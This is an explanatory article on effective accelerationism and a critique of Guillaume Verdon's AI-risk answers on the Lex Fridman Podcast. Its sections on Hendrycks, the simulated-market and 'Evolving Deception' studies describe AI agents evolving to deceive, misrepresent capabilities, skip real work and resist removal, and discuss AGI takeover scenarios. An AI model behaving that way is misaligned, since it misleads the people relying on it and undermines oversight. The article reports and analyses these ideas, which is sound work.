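# Long podcast interviews with effective accelerationist leaders

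## Effective accelerationism and why its leaders use podcasts

Effective accelerationism began online in 2022. Its members believe that faster technological growth is the best course for civilization, and that artificial intelligence matters more to that growth than anything else. They shorten the name to e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack" (Fortune, 2023). The movement's founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos. Its best-known ally is the investor Marc Andreessen. Both men have written manifestos, but they have explained their views at greatest length in podcast interviews lasting one to three hours, with some hosts who argued with them and others who agreed from the start.

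### Origins

The movement grew out of Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms on the site that is now X. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript of one such session, records Verdon and his co-founder, the anonymous account Bayeslord, recalling the early days. Five or ten people, perhaps twenty, would join at three or four in the morning. They made fun of AI safety and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats the dangers of AI as one of its main causes. Verdon and Bayeslord credited the name "effective accelerationism", a joke about effective altruism, to a participant they remembered as Zesty.

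Bayeslord also had a more serious motive. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that if some easily made technology could destroy civilization, the world would need measures such as worldwide surveillance and a world government to be safe. Bayeslord, however, summed up the paper as a recommendation for those measures, and by early 2022 feared that people with money and influence over AI policy were drifting towards such a system.

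Verdon announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's essay in The New Atlantis, reports that several users responded by asking what the f*** e/acc was, and that the founders used the question as the title of a post in their Substack newsletter. The fullest early statement is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and Bayeslord, July 10, 2022), which sets out the philosophy in point form. They kept it short on purpose. Bayeslord said in the Twitter Space that they were busy and didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals, and that leaving the doctrine hard to read had given critics less to attack. Because e/acc first spread by avoiding long arguments, it is a little surprising that its founder later embraced three-hour interviews.

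### What e/acc claims, and what safety advocates believe

The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begin with a claim about physics, that the universe favours whatever captures and uses more energy. Most of their practical content comes from a separate argument about variety. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, showed that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate proportional to how much its members differ in fitness. Jezos and Bayeslord apply this to companies, cultures and laws. They argue that when many firms try many things, the successful ones spread, and that the economy adapts faster the more the firms differ, so a regulator who makes them all behave alike slows adaptation.

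They also argue that a regulator cannot make up the loss by planning well. They say any model of society simple enough for an official to understand will leave out most of what drives it, and a central authority fails everywhere at once if somebody corrupts the people at the top. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, an idea they trace to Nick Land, the philosopher who wrote accelerationism's founding text.

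Fisher's result concerns inherited differences in a breeding population, so applying it to firms is an analogy. It also concerns only the speed of adaptation, and a market can adapt quickly towards something its customers come to regret.

Jezos and Bayeslord also write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. They attribute the strongest version of this view, which they call post-humanism, to "parts of e/acc", including Verdon. Someone can therefore identify as e/acc and want faster AI without hoping that humanity will be replaced.

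The nearer goals are more familiar. Lex Fridman, who hosts a long-running interview show about science and technology, read four of them to Verdon in December 2023. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* lists them: harness more energy, at first through nuclear fission; encourage population and economic growth; build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work; and develop travel between planets and stars.

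Two further ideas come up in almost every interview Verdon gives. One is hyperstition, his word for an idea that helps to make itself true because people believe it. He thinks that dread of AI makes bad outcomes more likely and that confidence does the reverse, which makes optimism almost a duty. The other is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them, to the disadvantage of smaller rivals. Verdon suspects that large AI companies find talk of catastrophe useful for this purpose.

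Safety advocates, whom he calls "doomers" and "decels", also expect AI to transform the world. They think nobody yet knows how to make a system more capable than its makers reliably do what they want, and that a mistake with such a system could be impossible to undo. Many of them estimate the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, a figure both camps call p(doom). Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher whose argument Fridman put to Verdon, agrees that AI develops by a kind of evolution but sees this as a danger, because selection may favour AIs over the humans who built them.

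In the autumn of 2023, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, called for independent auditors inside AI laboratories, a third of AI research budgets to be spent on safety, compulsory safeguards once a model shows dangerous abilities, and legal liability for foreseeable harms. Other advocates go further and ask for a worldwide pause.

The main disagreement is over whether competition will make AI safer or more dangerous. The technology critic Molly White doesn't think the dispute is deep. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, she treats both effective altruism and e/acc as thin philosophical cover for the tech industry's usual impulses.

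### Verdon and Andreessen

Verdon is from Montreal and began in theoretical physics, studying black holes. He told Fridman that he had hoped to find the few equations that describe the universe, lost faith in that project, and turned to building machines that could understand nature better than he could. At the University of Waterloo he helped start TensorFlow Quantum, software for combining machine learning with quantum computing. He then worked at X, formerly Google X, the secretive research arm of Google's parent company. He started the anonymous account during those years. He said that he felt watched and that guarding his speech had begun to narrow his thoughts. After leaving, he moved back in with his parents, sold his car, bought graphics processors and founded Extropic, which designs chips that would use the random motion of matter to run AI models.

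In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Verdon. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the reporters had compared recordings of his scientific talks with Jezos's voice in Twitter Spaces, and had gone through company filings and his private Facebook account. He said they contacted his investors before publication and told him, when he had just passed 50,000 followers, that his identity was a matter of public interest. Verdon called exposing him a way of suppressing speech, because powerful people now knew where to apply pressure. Fridman asked whether anonymity is good for society and whether it might shelter armies of bots. He did not raise the obvious argument for the article, that a man who campaigns against AI regulation while raising money for an AI company has a stake in the outcome that readers of an anonymous account cannot see.

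The exposure also forced Extropic to reveal itself, and the company had a first funding round of $14.1 million to announce. Verdon quickly told the story himself, appearing on December 8 in Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), which was billed as the inside story and included Bayeslord on the panel. The Fridman interview came out three weeks later.

Andreessen was already a public figure. He co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which invests in AI companies and runs its own podcasts. He joined the Twitter Space of early 2023 and called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", though he wondered aloud whether he counted as a full member of e/acc. He argued from economics rather than physics. Since the 1970s, he said, the main problem of Western society has been stagnation,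 and when an economy stops growing, politics becomes a fight over shares. Verdon agreed, saying "Nailed it." Andreessen is best described as a techno-optimist, someone who expects technology to improve life if left largely free. He later named Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*.

### Posts for reach, podcasts for nuance

Verdon has explained twice, three years apart, why he gives long interviews. In 2023 he told Fridman that the jokes had been camouflage. People who care about their status don't like to be seen arguing with a cartoon frog, he said, so the movement could grow before anyone serious attacked it. But he added that social media rewards polarization and is poorly suited to careful discussion. He said e/acc was now big enough for serious debates, and he was considering a series of them.

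He was blunter in 2026, in an interview that the physicist Steve Hsu released as Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He said the old Twitter algorithm pushed every question towards two extremes, because furious agreement and furious disagreement both counted as engagement. So he took the position farthest from the prevailing one, whatever his own view, and invented a character to hold it. He said long, nuanced posts take ages to write and hardly anyone reads them, while he can put out a hundred short ones in a day, so he keeps nuance for podcasts. He described the whole effort as a war for space in people's minds, fought because opinion comes before policy, and added, "we won, right? At least for now". He gave no evidence that the posts had changed policy, except that he liked the policy that followed.

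These accounts differ more than they seem to. In 2023 the memes sounded like a stage that e/acc was about to outgrow, but by 2026 they had a permanent role alongside the interviews. This helps Verdon. If the posts deliberately overstate his views, the interview is where he gives his real ones, and a host who never brings up the posts lets him be extreme in one place and reasonable in another. He had also told Fridman that he and Beff had by then "fully merged", which makes it harder to dismiss the posts as performance.

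There is a plainer motive as well. He has a company to promote, and Fridman gave Extropic and its technology more than ten minutes.

### The format

The typical interview has one guest and one host, and the host is seldom a reporter. Fridman is a computer scientist. Hsu is a physics professor who has founded several companies, and the page for his episode carries a hiring notice for an AI start-up. The investor Joe Lonsdale, another of Verdon's hosts, describes e/acc on his site as "the antidote" to gloom about technology, as its founders would, though he also promises a discussion of first principles. Among the exceptions, Upstream featured Verdon as part of a group, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, published a list of sources with its interview, including the *Forbes* article.

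The Fridman episode runs for two hours and 52 minutes and covers quantum gravity, aliens, billionaires and Verdon's diet. That length gives Verdon time to build an argument in more steps than a post could hold. It also gives him time to make dozens of factual statements. Fridman often questions Verdon's ideas but rarely questions these statements, and a host could not stop to check each one without disrupting the interview.

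Transcripts partly make up for this. Many shows publish them, so anyone can check what the guest said and whether the host challenged it. Fridman's page, however, warns of errors, and at one point it quotes Verdon as saying "I'm four billionaires", where Fortune reported that he said he was *for* billionaires.

### Three degrees of challenge

Readers can use a transcript to sort claims by how the host and guest dealt with them in the interview. This sorting doesn't show whether a claim is true. The host may leave a claim undisputed because it is true or out of politeness, and a false claim can hold up against repeated objections. All three examples below come from the Lex Fridman Podcast.

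An unchallenged claim is one that nobody in the recording disputes. Late in the interview, for example, Verdon said that effective altruists were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI", the company behind ChatGPT. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two directors with the closest ties to effective altruism, had left that board in November 2023, after its failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fridman did not dispute the claim and next asked about Verdon's perfect working day.

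In a single challenge, someone raises an objection, the speaker answers, and the conversation moves on, whether or not the answer met the objection. Fridman asked Verdon whether there was any argument for a cautious middle course between stopping AI and racing ahead. Verdon replied that the market would provide the caution, since nobody puts money into things that harm them. Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information, manipulation and bad faith. Verdon said that this is why we need freedom of speech and information. His answer is weak because free speech alone doesn't ensure that buyers learn what a company has kept secret, but Fridman moved on to his next topic.

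Fridman pressed Verdon on the dangers of AI. Verdon refused to give a p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, saying that the future is too chaotic to calculate. Fridman replied that people can still reason about how a powerful technology might hurt them, even without a number. Verdon answered that a few people monopolizing AI was the more likely danger. Fridman then asked whether an AGI might itself become the dictator. Verdon thought that a single controlling mind would work badly, like a firm in which 10,000 employees all report to one boss.

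## Verdon on the Lex Fridman Podcast, December 2023: the questions about AI risk

Verdon and Fridman spend about 47 minutes of their interview, a little over a quarter of the episode, on the dangers of AI. Most of that falls in one stretch, from 35:54 to 1:13:23, and they return to the subject from 2:07:26 to 2:13:56 and from 2:25:05 to 2:27:54. The total is generous because it includes a digression on chip factories and some talk about Elon Musk's motives. The part in which Fridman asks whether AI itself might kill or rule people runs from 53:54 to 1:13:23, under 20 minutes, or 11% of the episode.

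### Leaving safety to the market

Fridman began (35:54) by asking whether e/acc has any room for thinking about danger, or whether people should just build as fast as possible because that's what the universe wants. Verdon replied that critics paint his side as reckless, but that he believes whoever deploys an AI system is, or should be, liable for what it does. He argued that companies would therefore avoid putting unreliable AI into their products, and the makers of reliable AI would win. He thought this would work better than heavy regulation, which the largest AI companies would write to suit themselves.

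That answers the question, and it is much milder than the e/acc posts. It also depends on the law more than Verdon acknowledged, because a buyer who faces no liability has much less reason to care about harm to strangers. Liability is also limited, because a court can take from a company only what the company owns. A firm weighing a small chance of an enormous disaster therefore has reason to fear bankruptcy but no financial reason to fear anything worse. This limit hardly matters for a faulty customer-service bot, but it matters a lot for the catastrophes that worry safety advocates. Fridman didn't raise this problem and turned instead to some proposals.

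### The four proposals from Bengio, Hinton and others

At 38:18 Fridman read out four of the proposals that Bengio, Hinton and many other scientists had published that October. The four covered auditors, safety budgets, safeguards and liability. He asked whether Verdon agreed with any of them.

Verdon responded to two of the proposals. He called spending a third of AI research budgets on safety "very arbitrary", and said companies would spend whatever they needed to make their products reliable enough to sell. He said auditing firms would appear without being required, because customers would want proof of reliability. He had accepted the idea of liability a minute earlier and did not return to it. He did not address the remaining proposal, that companies must adopt safety measures if they find dangerous capabilities in their models. Instead he warned of a government-backed AI cartel and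 called for "separation of AI and state". Fridman did not press him on the omission and asked about monopolies.

The two sides were far apart even where they seemed close. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; revised version published in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for safety funding comparable to the funding for making AI more capable. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. Verdon was right that a third is a round number with no calculation behind it. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement spending on AI safety*. But Verdon's alternative assumes that the amount a firm must spend to sell its product is also enough to protect everyone else, which is the point in dispute. Fridman also made the proposal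 sound harsher than it is by speaking of forcing companies and governments to spend the money, whereas the scientists "call on" companies and public funders to do so.

The word "auditor" also covered two different jobs. Verdon's auditor tests a finished product for potential buyers. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to give outsiders access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development, so they can look for abilities such as copying itself, breaking into computers or helping to make a pandemic pathogen. Someone buying a coding assistant has little reason to pay for that search, since the harm would mostly fall on other people.

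Fridman told Verdon that he, Verdon, had "kind of mentioned" the liability proposal, but Verdon had put the responsibility on whoever deploys a system. Bengio and colleagues put it on the developers and owners of the most advanced models, for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. Anyone can download and run open-source AI, so its developer and deployer are often different people. Verdon campaigns for open-source AI, and his version would exempt many of the developers he defends.

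Verdon skipped the proposal that might have been the hardest for him to dismiss. Bengio and colleagues ask companies for "if-then" commitments, in which a company states in advance what it will do if a model has a particular dangerous ability. They also want legal requirements that tighten when AI advances quickly and relax when it doesn't. Someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary should expect such rules to burden companies very little, and Fridman could have asked Verdon why he would object to them.

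Fridman's list also left out the recommendations Verdon was most likely to oppose. The Logic reported that the scientists wanted regulators to track who uses computing power to develop models, require developers to register those models, and license "exceptionally capable" ones. Verdon attacked registration an hour and a half later, but neither man connected it with this paper.

### Could one company run away with it?

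Fridman asked whether a company could gain a monopoly by making a big leap and keeping its methods secret (42:01). Verdon doubted that any leap would be so sudden. He expected AI to improve exponentially, without ever shooting up to infinity, and thought open-source models could stay close enough behind the leaders to stop any of them from dominating.

Fridman then asked whether a monopoly was possible. He said nuclear weapons show that some technologies have engineering barriers that nobody in a basement can cross, and AGI might be one of them (44:31). Verdon replied, "That's what we're trying to avoid," which expressed his opposition to a monopoly but didn't address whether one was possible. He then discussed the few companies on which the supply of AI chips depends: Nvidia, which designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC needs. He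 said his own work was meant to create many more ways of building AI hardware.

### Hendrycks, wolves and dogs

Fridman asked Verdon whether he feared that AI would replace humans (50:13). Verdon said people would most likely augment themselves with AI, and described the alternative as going back to the forest. Fridman then summarised Dan Hendrycks's warning that natural selection could favour AIs over humans (53:54).

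Hendrycks's argument starts close to Verdon's own. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. None of this requires genes. Companies make many different AIs, build new ones out of old ones and copy whatever succeeds, so AI meets all three. Hendrycks also cites Fisher's theorem about variation and the speed of adaptation, which e/acc's founders use to defend free markets.

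Hendrycks then considers which AIs would spread. Suppose one company orders its AI agent never to break the law, and another orders its agent never to get caught. The second agent has more options, so over time it should make more money, and competitors will copy it. Similarly, a firm will be slower to get rid of an AI that is built into its daily work than one that is easy to switch off. This can happen without any engineer intending it or any AI wanting to survive. Hendrycks concludes that competition will tend to produce deceptive, power-seeking systems that are hard to remove, and that safety-minded developers can't prevent this alone, because less careful ones will outcompete them.

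Verdon replied (54:36) that selection is already working in people's favour, because companies run the AIs that are useful to people and drop the rest, much as humans turned wolves into dogs. This is a real objection, and Boudry and Friederich later made a scholarly version of it in *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 philosophy paper. They argue that Hendrycks overlooks who controls reproduction. Selection in the wild often favours selfishness, but breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from mating, so selection can produce gentleness instead. They say AI is still under breeders' control, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself.

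But Boudry and Friederich add two warnings that Verdon left out. First, domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for killing. Second, domesticated animals can go feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that very intelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they began to reproduce without supervision.

Boudry returned to the question in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). By then, the scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry had drawn a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AIs reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in the open with nobody in charge. Boudry thinks ecosystem scenarios are further away than the scientists do. All four treat human control as something people could lose, whereas Verdon takes it for granted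 in his comparison with dogs.

The comparison has another weakness even while people remain in control. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but someone who buys AI often can't tell whether its work is good. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread merely by appearing useful.

In an October 2026 experiment that bears directly on this, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues set twenty AI agents to do arithmetic with five-digit numbers over 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their written instructions. Each earned money for every answer it submitted. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with an altered copy of one of the most profitable survivors.

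In one market a wrong answer brought a heavy fine, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, mistakes carried no fine but agents paid for each token (a short piece of text) they produced, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Working through a sum takes tokens, so the agents that survived were the ones instructed not to do it, in one case with a prompt that began "You are a silent calculator". The agents had no information about the payment rules, so they could not have been gaming them. When the experimenters removed agents at random instead, accuracy drifted upwards if anything, which suggests that the second market itself caused the fall.

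Verdon described the first of these markets to Fridman, and it behaved as he predicted. The second is artificial, since no business would keep paying for sums that are wrong nine times out of ten. But Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real AI systems charge for tokens or limit them, and that in some jobs nobody checks the answers. Their result supports Verdon's view when buyers can see mistakes, but counts against it when they can't.

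*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to what Hendrycks fears. Its agents bid against each other for contracts and revised their own strategies as they went. Without constraints, they drifted towards misrepresenting what they could do, even where honest bidding could have worked. Competition pushed them towards deceit even though they changed by learning rather than by dying out.

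Fridman had none of this evidence in 2023, and he didn't question the comparison with dogs. He objected more generally (55:40) that people can't foresee all the consequences of AI and that the damage could be very large. Verdon cut in with "The scale of the upside", and the conversation turned to what humanity would lose by stopping.

### The middle ground

Verdon said humanity could either build AI, merge with it and spread to other planets, or accept "a hard cutoff" and give up all of that (56:14). He said he felt a responsibility to the many future people who would exist only if civilization grew.

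Hendrycks had already published an answer to this argument. He wrote that if the cosmic ambitions are taken at face value, each year of delay in AI would at worst lose a few colonized galaxies, while a rushed mistake could lose the entire future. If future people are what matters, the loss from caution looks small. Verdon's best reply would be that delays can become permanent. He could have cited the closure of Germany's nuclear plants, which he had blamed on green movements earlier in the episode.

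Fridman asked the simpler question of whether there was a middle ground (56:58). In this exchange, Verdon relied on the market for caution and on free speech to correct the market's faults. He would have found it harder to answer an objection that didn't depend on poor information. He said that people won't put money into things that have negative utility "to them", but much of the worry about AI concerns harm to other people. A factory's customers may know all about its pollution and still buy its products because they live upstream.

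Competition can make this worse. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies, governments and armies might have to hand more decisions to AI and cut back on expensive human checks, or else lose to rivals that do. Even with perfect information, each could still decide that it would lose too much by slowing down alone.

### Chaos and p(doom)

At 57:56, Fridman asked Verdon for his p(doom), and Verdon gave several reasons for not having one. He said that humans evolved to dwell on frightening futures and that neurotic people do it most, so the futures they imagine are a biased sample. He also said that there are far too many possible futures to survey, and that in a chaotic system a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. He added that anyone who could make such predictions would be rich from trading shares. This last argument is weak, because a trader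 who correctly bet on human extinction could not collect the winnings.

Yet Verdon made some predictions himself. He said we know from the laws of physics that civilization will want to grow. At 1:03:23 he said that tyranny by a few people in control of AI had a "much higher likelihood" than the scenarios of people whose fears, as he put it, came from the *Terminator* films. It's hard to see how he could rank one future above another if nobody can put odds on the future, and Fridman didn't ask him about this.

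If chaos leaves room for Verdon's forecast of growth, it also leaves room for a rough estimate of p(doom). Chaos ruins detailed forecasts but often leaves averages predictable. We can't predict whether it will snow in Montreal on a particular day next January, but we know that January will be colder than July. Verdon says something of this kind late in the episode (2:31:12), when he calls his claim about growth a statistical statement about the future. Whether most people will be alive in a hundred years is also a very broad question, much more like the climate than like one day's snow. Verdon's forecast isn't reassuring either. He says that whatever grows and replicates best will become more common. Hendrycks would agree, and would expect the AIs to be what grows and replicates best.

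Verdon's ranking of tyranny above AI takeover is better supported. People with too much power have done terrible things throughout history, which he called a "data-driven prior", and no AI has ever seized a country. But AI did not exist for nearly all of that history, so the record would make tyranny look more likely whether or not it is.

Verdon also said that he asks "doomers" to lay out the chain of events leading to disaster and to give a probability for each step. Usually, he said, one of the steps turns out to be very unlikely. This is a fair way to test a particular story, but a poor way to estimate the overall danger. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But if there are many separate routes to disaster, their chances add up, and ruling out one doesn't rule out the others. Verdon was also asking safety advocates for the same sort of numbers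 he had just said nobody can calculate.

Fridman replied that people can reason about danger without a number (1:01:23). This was a sensible objection to the refusal, but he didn't use it to test the forecasts Verdon was making at the same time.

### Could AGI become the dictator?

Fridman asked whether AGI might itself become a dictator (1:04:43). He imagined people handing the allocation of resources to AGI because it is better at the job, and the AGI later deciding that humans are dispensable.

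Verdon answered that a single controlling mind would be inefficient. He said nature and business have both ended up with hierarchies in which the lower levels handle details quickly and the upper levels take a slower, wider view. Quantum computers also correct errors best this way. He expected AI to break up into smaller systems that communicate with one another, and mentioned that he was working on hardware that would help distribute computing.

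Verdon may be right about efficiency, but inefficient dictators have held on to power for decades, including Stalin, whom Fridman had just mentioned. A well-organized hierarchy consisting only of AIs would also meet all of Verdon's criteria for good design, and humans could be just as powerless under it. Verdon also didn't address the first half of Fridman's scenario, in which people give the power away. Bengio and colleagues make the same point, writing that AI systems won't need to plot for influence if people freely hand it over.

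Fridman then asked whether there would always be competition at the top, and Verdon said yes. At 1:12:04, Fridman said he hoped AGI had no "failure mode" of its own, since Verdon was mostly describing human systems. This is the best objection in the episode. Verdon's evidence came from companies and economies made of people, who die, need each other and can't copy themselves, and Fridman had noticed that AGI might not resemble them. Unfortunately, he expressed the objection as a hope and immediately added another, that a new competitor would always emerge to challenge a monopoly. Verdon answered the second by listing OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral, and Fridman next asked about quantum entanglement.

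Verdon's strongest argument against a sudden takeover came more than an hour later, in reply to a question about the singularity (2:25:05). He said that he had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, and that it was much harder than people think when they imagine a human-level AI quickly learning to manipulate matter and build tiny robots. Learning how matter behaves takes a great many experiments or simulations that need enormous computing power, however intelligent the AI is. This counts against stories in which an AI takes over in days. It has less force against a slow takeover, in which companies and governments come to depend on AI over many years, and Fridman did not connect the argument to that possibility.

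### The executive order and the GPUs

When Fridman asked about Musk, who supports AI regulation, Verdon objected to the recent executive order, which he said claimed that open-source language models were dual-use technologies that the government should control (2:09:59). He added, "Then everybody needs to register their GPU and their big matrices with the government." A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI and video games. Fridman went straight to his next question.

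President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports only on very large models and very large computing clusters. The initial threshold for models was 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. As far as anyone knows, no general-purpose model available at the time had reached the threshold. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results.

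The order's hardware rule applied to anyone with a cluster in a single data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to qualify. The GPUs that Verdon bought after leaving Google, worth about $100,000, would have provided less than a thousandth of the threshold.

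He was more accurate about "dual-use". The order used the term for models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. An open-source model could fall within that definition. The order asked for a study of the risks and benefits of letting people download such models, but it did not put them under government control. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring the risks and not restricting the models for the time being.

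Verdon could fairly have said that the thresholds might change. The order allowed the Commerce Department to update them, and even a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. Fridman could then have discussed this as a prediction about where the policy was heading. Listeners instead heard that a rule for giant data centres applied to hobbyists.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it by then.

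### Does safety matter to e/acc?

At 2:11:08, Fridman said that people caricature e/acc as progress at any cost, and asked Verdon how important AI safety is to the movement. Verdon said that he would probably support safety work if nobody else were doing it, and that his aim was to restore balance. He then talked about urgency and the inspiration of reaching the stars.

This told listeners very little about how much safety work Verdon thinks is enough. Fridman offered his own summary, which began "So you're saying AI safety is important to you" and suggested that Verdon objected only to people using it to gain control. Verdon hadn't said that safety was important to him, but he accepted the summary and expanded on the point about control. He said safety is "the perfect cover" for centralizing power because there is always more of it to demand. A government that has made AI 99.9999% safe can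 still demand 99.99999%, and full surveillance to achieve it.

People can stop adding nines, as aviation regulators do when they set standards that aircraft makers can meet. Verdon also said that supporters of AI safety had proposed a "global panopticon", apparently thinking of the Bostrom paper that had alarmed his co-founder. But the scientists whose proposals Fridman had read out earlier asked for something much narrower. In their revised text, they want the closest scrutiny for a handful of systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and they want governments to protect low-risk uses and academic research from undue bureaucracy. Fridman could have asked whether Verdon objected to that, but he agreed that history has some bad examples of centralized control and then asked about Extropic.

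### Extropic

Fridman and Verdon discuss Verdon's company, Extropic, and its technology from 2:13:56 to 2:25:05. Fridman asks what Extropic is trying to build, what Verdon learned from his earlier software and how he hires. Fridman never asks how AI regulation might affect the business.

Verdon's connection to his company was disclosed in the introduction, and the show's page for the episode links to the company's website. But during the discussion of risk, Verdon also proposed his own hardware as a remedy, once for the concentration of the chip industry (45:35) and once for the concentration of AI itself (1:07:09). He was recommending his own product as part of the solution to a danger he had described. He also said that he wrote the e/acc manifesto around the time he founded the company (20:31).

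The question matters because Verdon himself judges arguments by who profits from them, as in his suspicions about the large AI companies. Extropic needs demand for AI computing to keep growing, and a rule that makes only AI deployers liable would exempt chip designers. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, and he may well have started the company because he believed them. But if commercial interest is a reason to doubt the companies that ask for regulation, the same applies to a founder who opposes it, and Fridman had more than two hours to ask him about that.

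### Ten claims graded

The grades below cover only the recording. Fridman pressed Verdon hardest on his general ideas and did not dispute his descriptions of his opponents or of the law. These included a suggestion, which Verdon admitted was "more conspiratorial", that foreign adversaries amplify calls to slow technology down (31:53).

| Claim by Verdon | Time | Grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
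| Foreign adversaries amplify ideologies that favour slowing down | 31:53 | Unchallenged | Verdon offered Germany's nuclear closures as an example but no evidence about AI |
| The market will select for safe and reliable AI | 36:57 | Single challenge | Fridman objected at 57:21 that markets lack perfect information; Verdon appealed to free speech |
| Open-source AI can stop one company from running away | 43:09 | Pressed | Fridman raised nuclear weapons, then came back to monopoly at 1:12:11; Verdon pointed to existing competitors |
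| Markets will tame AI as people tamed wolves | 54:36 | Single challenge | Fridman raised unintended consequences; Verdon answered with the benefits of AI |
| The future is too chaotic for a p(doom) | 59:40 | Pressed | Fridman twice said that people can still reason about danger; Verdon turned to tyranny and then to efficiency |
| Tyranny by people is likelier than takeover by AI | 1:03:23 | Single challenge | Fridman asked whether AGI could be the tyrant, but not how Verdon had ranked the two |
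| A single controlling intelligence would work badly | 1:07:09 | Pressed | Fridman suggested that AGI might fail in ways human systems don't; Verdon listed AI companies |
| The executive order would make everybody register their GPUs | 2:09:59 | Unchallenged | False: the hardware rule covered only enormous clusters |
| Supporters of AI safety have proposed a global panopticon | 2:12:43 | Unchallenged | Fridman agreed that centralized control has a bad history |
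| The cost of learning about matter keeps AI's power in check | 2:25:09 | Unchallenged | A good argument against a sudden takeover, but weaker against a gradual one |

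## The claim that physics favours growth

When Verdon refused to give a p(doom), he said that the laws of physics are the only thing anyone can assume about the future (59:40). Much of e/acc rests on what he thinks those laws imply. He doesn't set out the whole argument in one place on the Lex Fridman Podcast, but its parts fit together like this:

1. Living things capture energy and turn it into heat far faster than a rock of similar mass (12:53).
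2. Arrangements of matter that do this better are "exponentially more likely" (10:23).
3. Civilization is one of these arrangements, so it tends to grow (59:40).
4. The future will therefore be "better and grander statistically" (about 16:00).
5. The process that produced us "is good and we should keep it going" (1:49:43), so we should accelerate.

The comparison with a rock is sound. Verdon bases the claim about likelihood on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist then at MIT, and told Fridman that he supports England's theory. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also cites England, and uses the term "dissipative adaptation" for the process by which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings.

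### England's inequality

A bacterium in warm broth can become two bacteria in 20 minutes. Nobody has seen the reverse, where one of the two turns back into broth. The laws that govern single atoms work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so the reverse must be possible, but it is extremely unlikely. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) shows how this unlikelihood relates to heat.

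He began with exact arrangements of atoms. If a change from one arrangement to another releases heat Q, the reverse change is e^(−Q) times as likely as the forward one, with Q measured in units of the typical energy of random thermal motion. A change that releases 10 units is about 22,000 times as likely to happen as to be reversed, and one that releases 20 units is about 485 million times as likely.

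"One bacterium" and "two bacteria" each cover an immense number of exact arrangements, so England averaged over them. The result can take this form:

heat released + change in internal entropy ≥ ln (forward probability ÷ reverse probability)

Internal entropy measures how many arrangements fit the description, and it falls when loose molecules join into something orderly. England's own version omits the forward probability because he defines the end state as whatever the system turns into, so the system is certain to reach it.

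Suppose a molecule copies itself, releasing 10 units of heat, while the internal entropy falls by 4. The left side is 6, and e⁶ is about 400, so the copying can be at most about 400 times likelier than its reversal. For copying to be a million times likelier than its reversal, the right side becomes 13.8, and the molecule must release at least 13.8 + 4 = 17.8 units. The inequality therefore gives the minimum heat a process must release to be unlikely to reverse.

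England applied this to *E. coli*. In his 2012 preprint, he estimated that one division releases 220 units of heat for each chemical link in the cell's proteins, and that the minimum is about 85. He thought it remarkable that the bacterium came so close to the limit. His finding that it wasted so little heat is an odd foundation for a movement that wants to use more energy.

He also compared RNA with DNA. A laboratory RNA molecule that doubled every hour and had a half-life of four years would have to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction supplies about 10. Because DNA lasts for tens of millions of years, copying it at the same speed would require 16, more than the reaction supplies.

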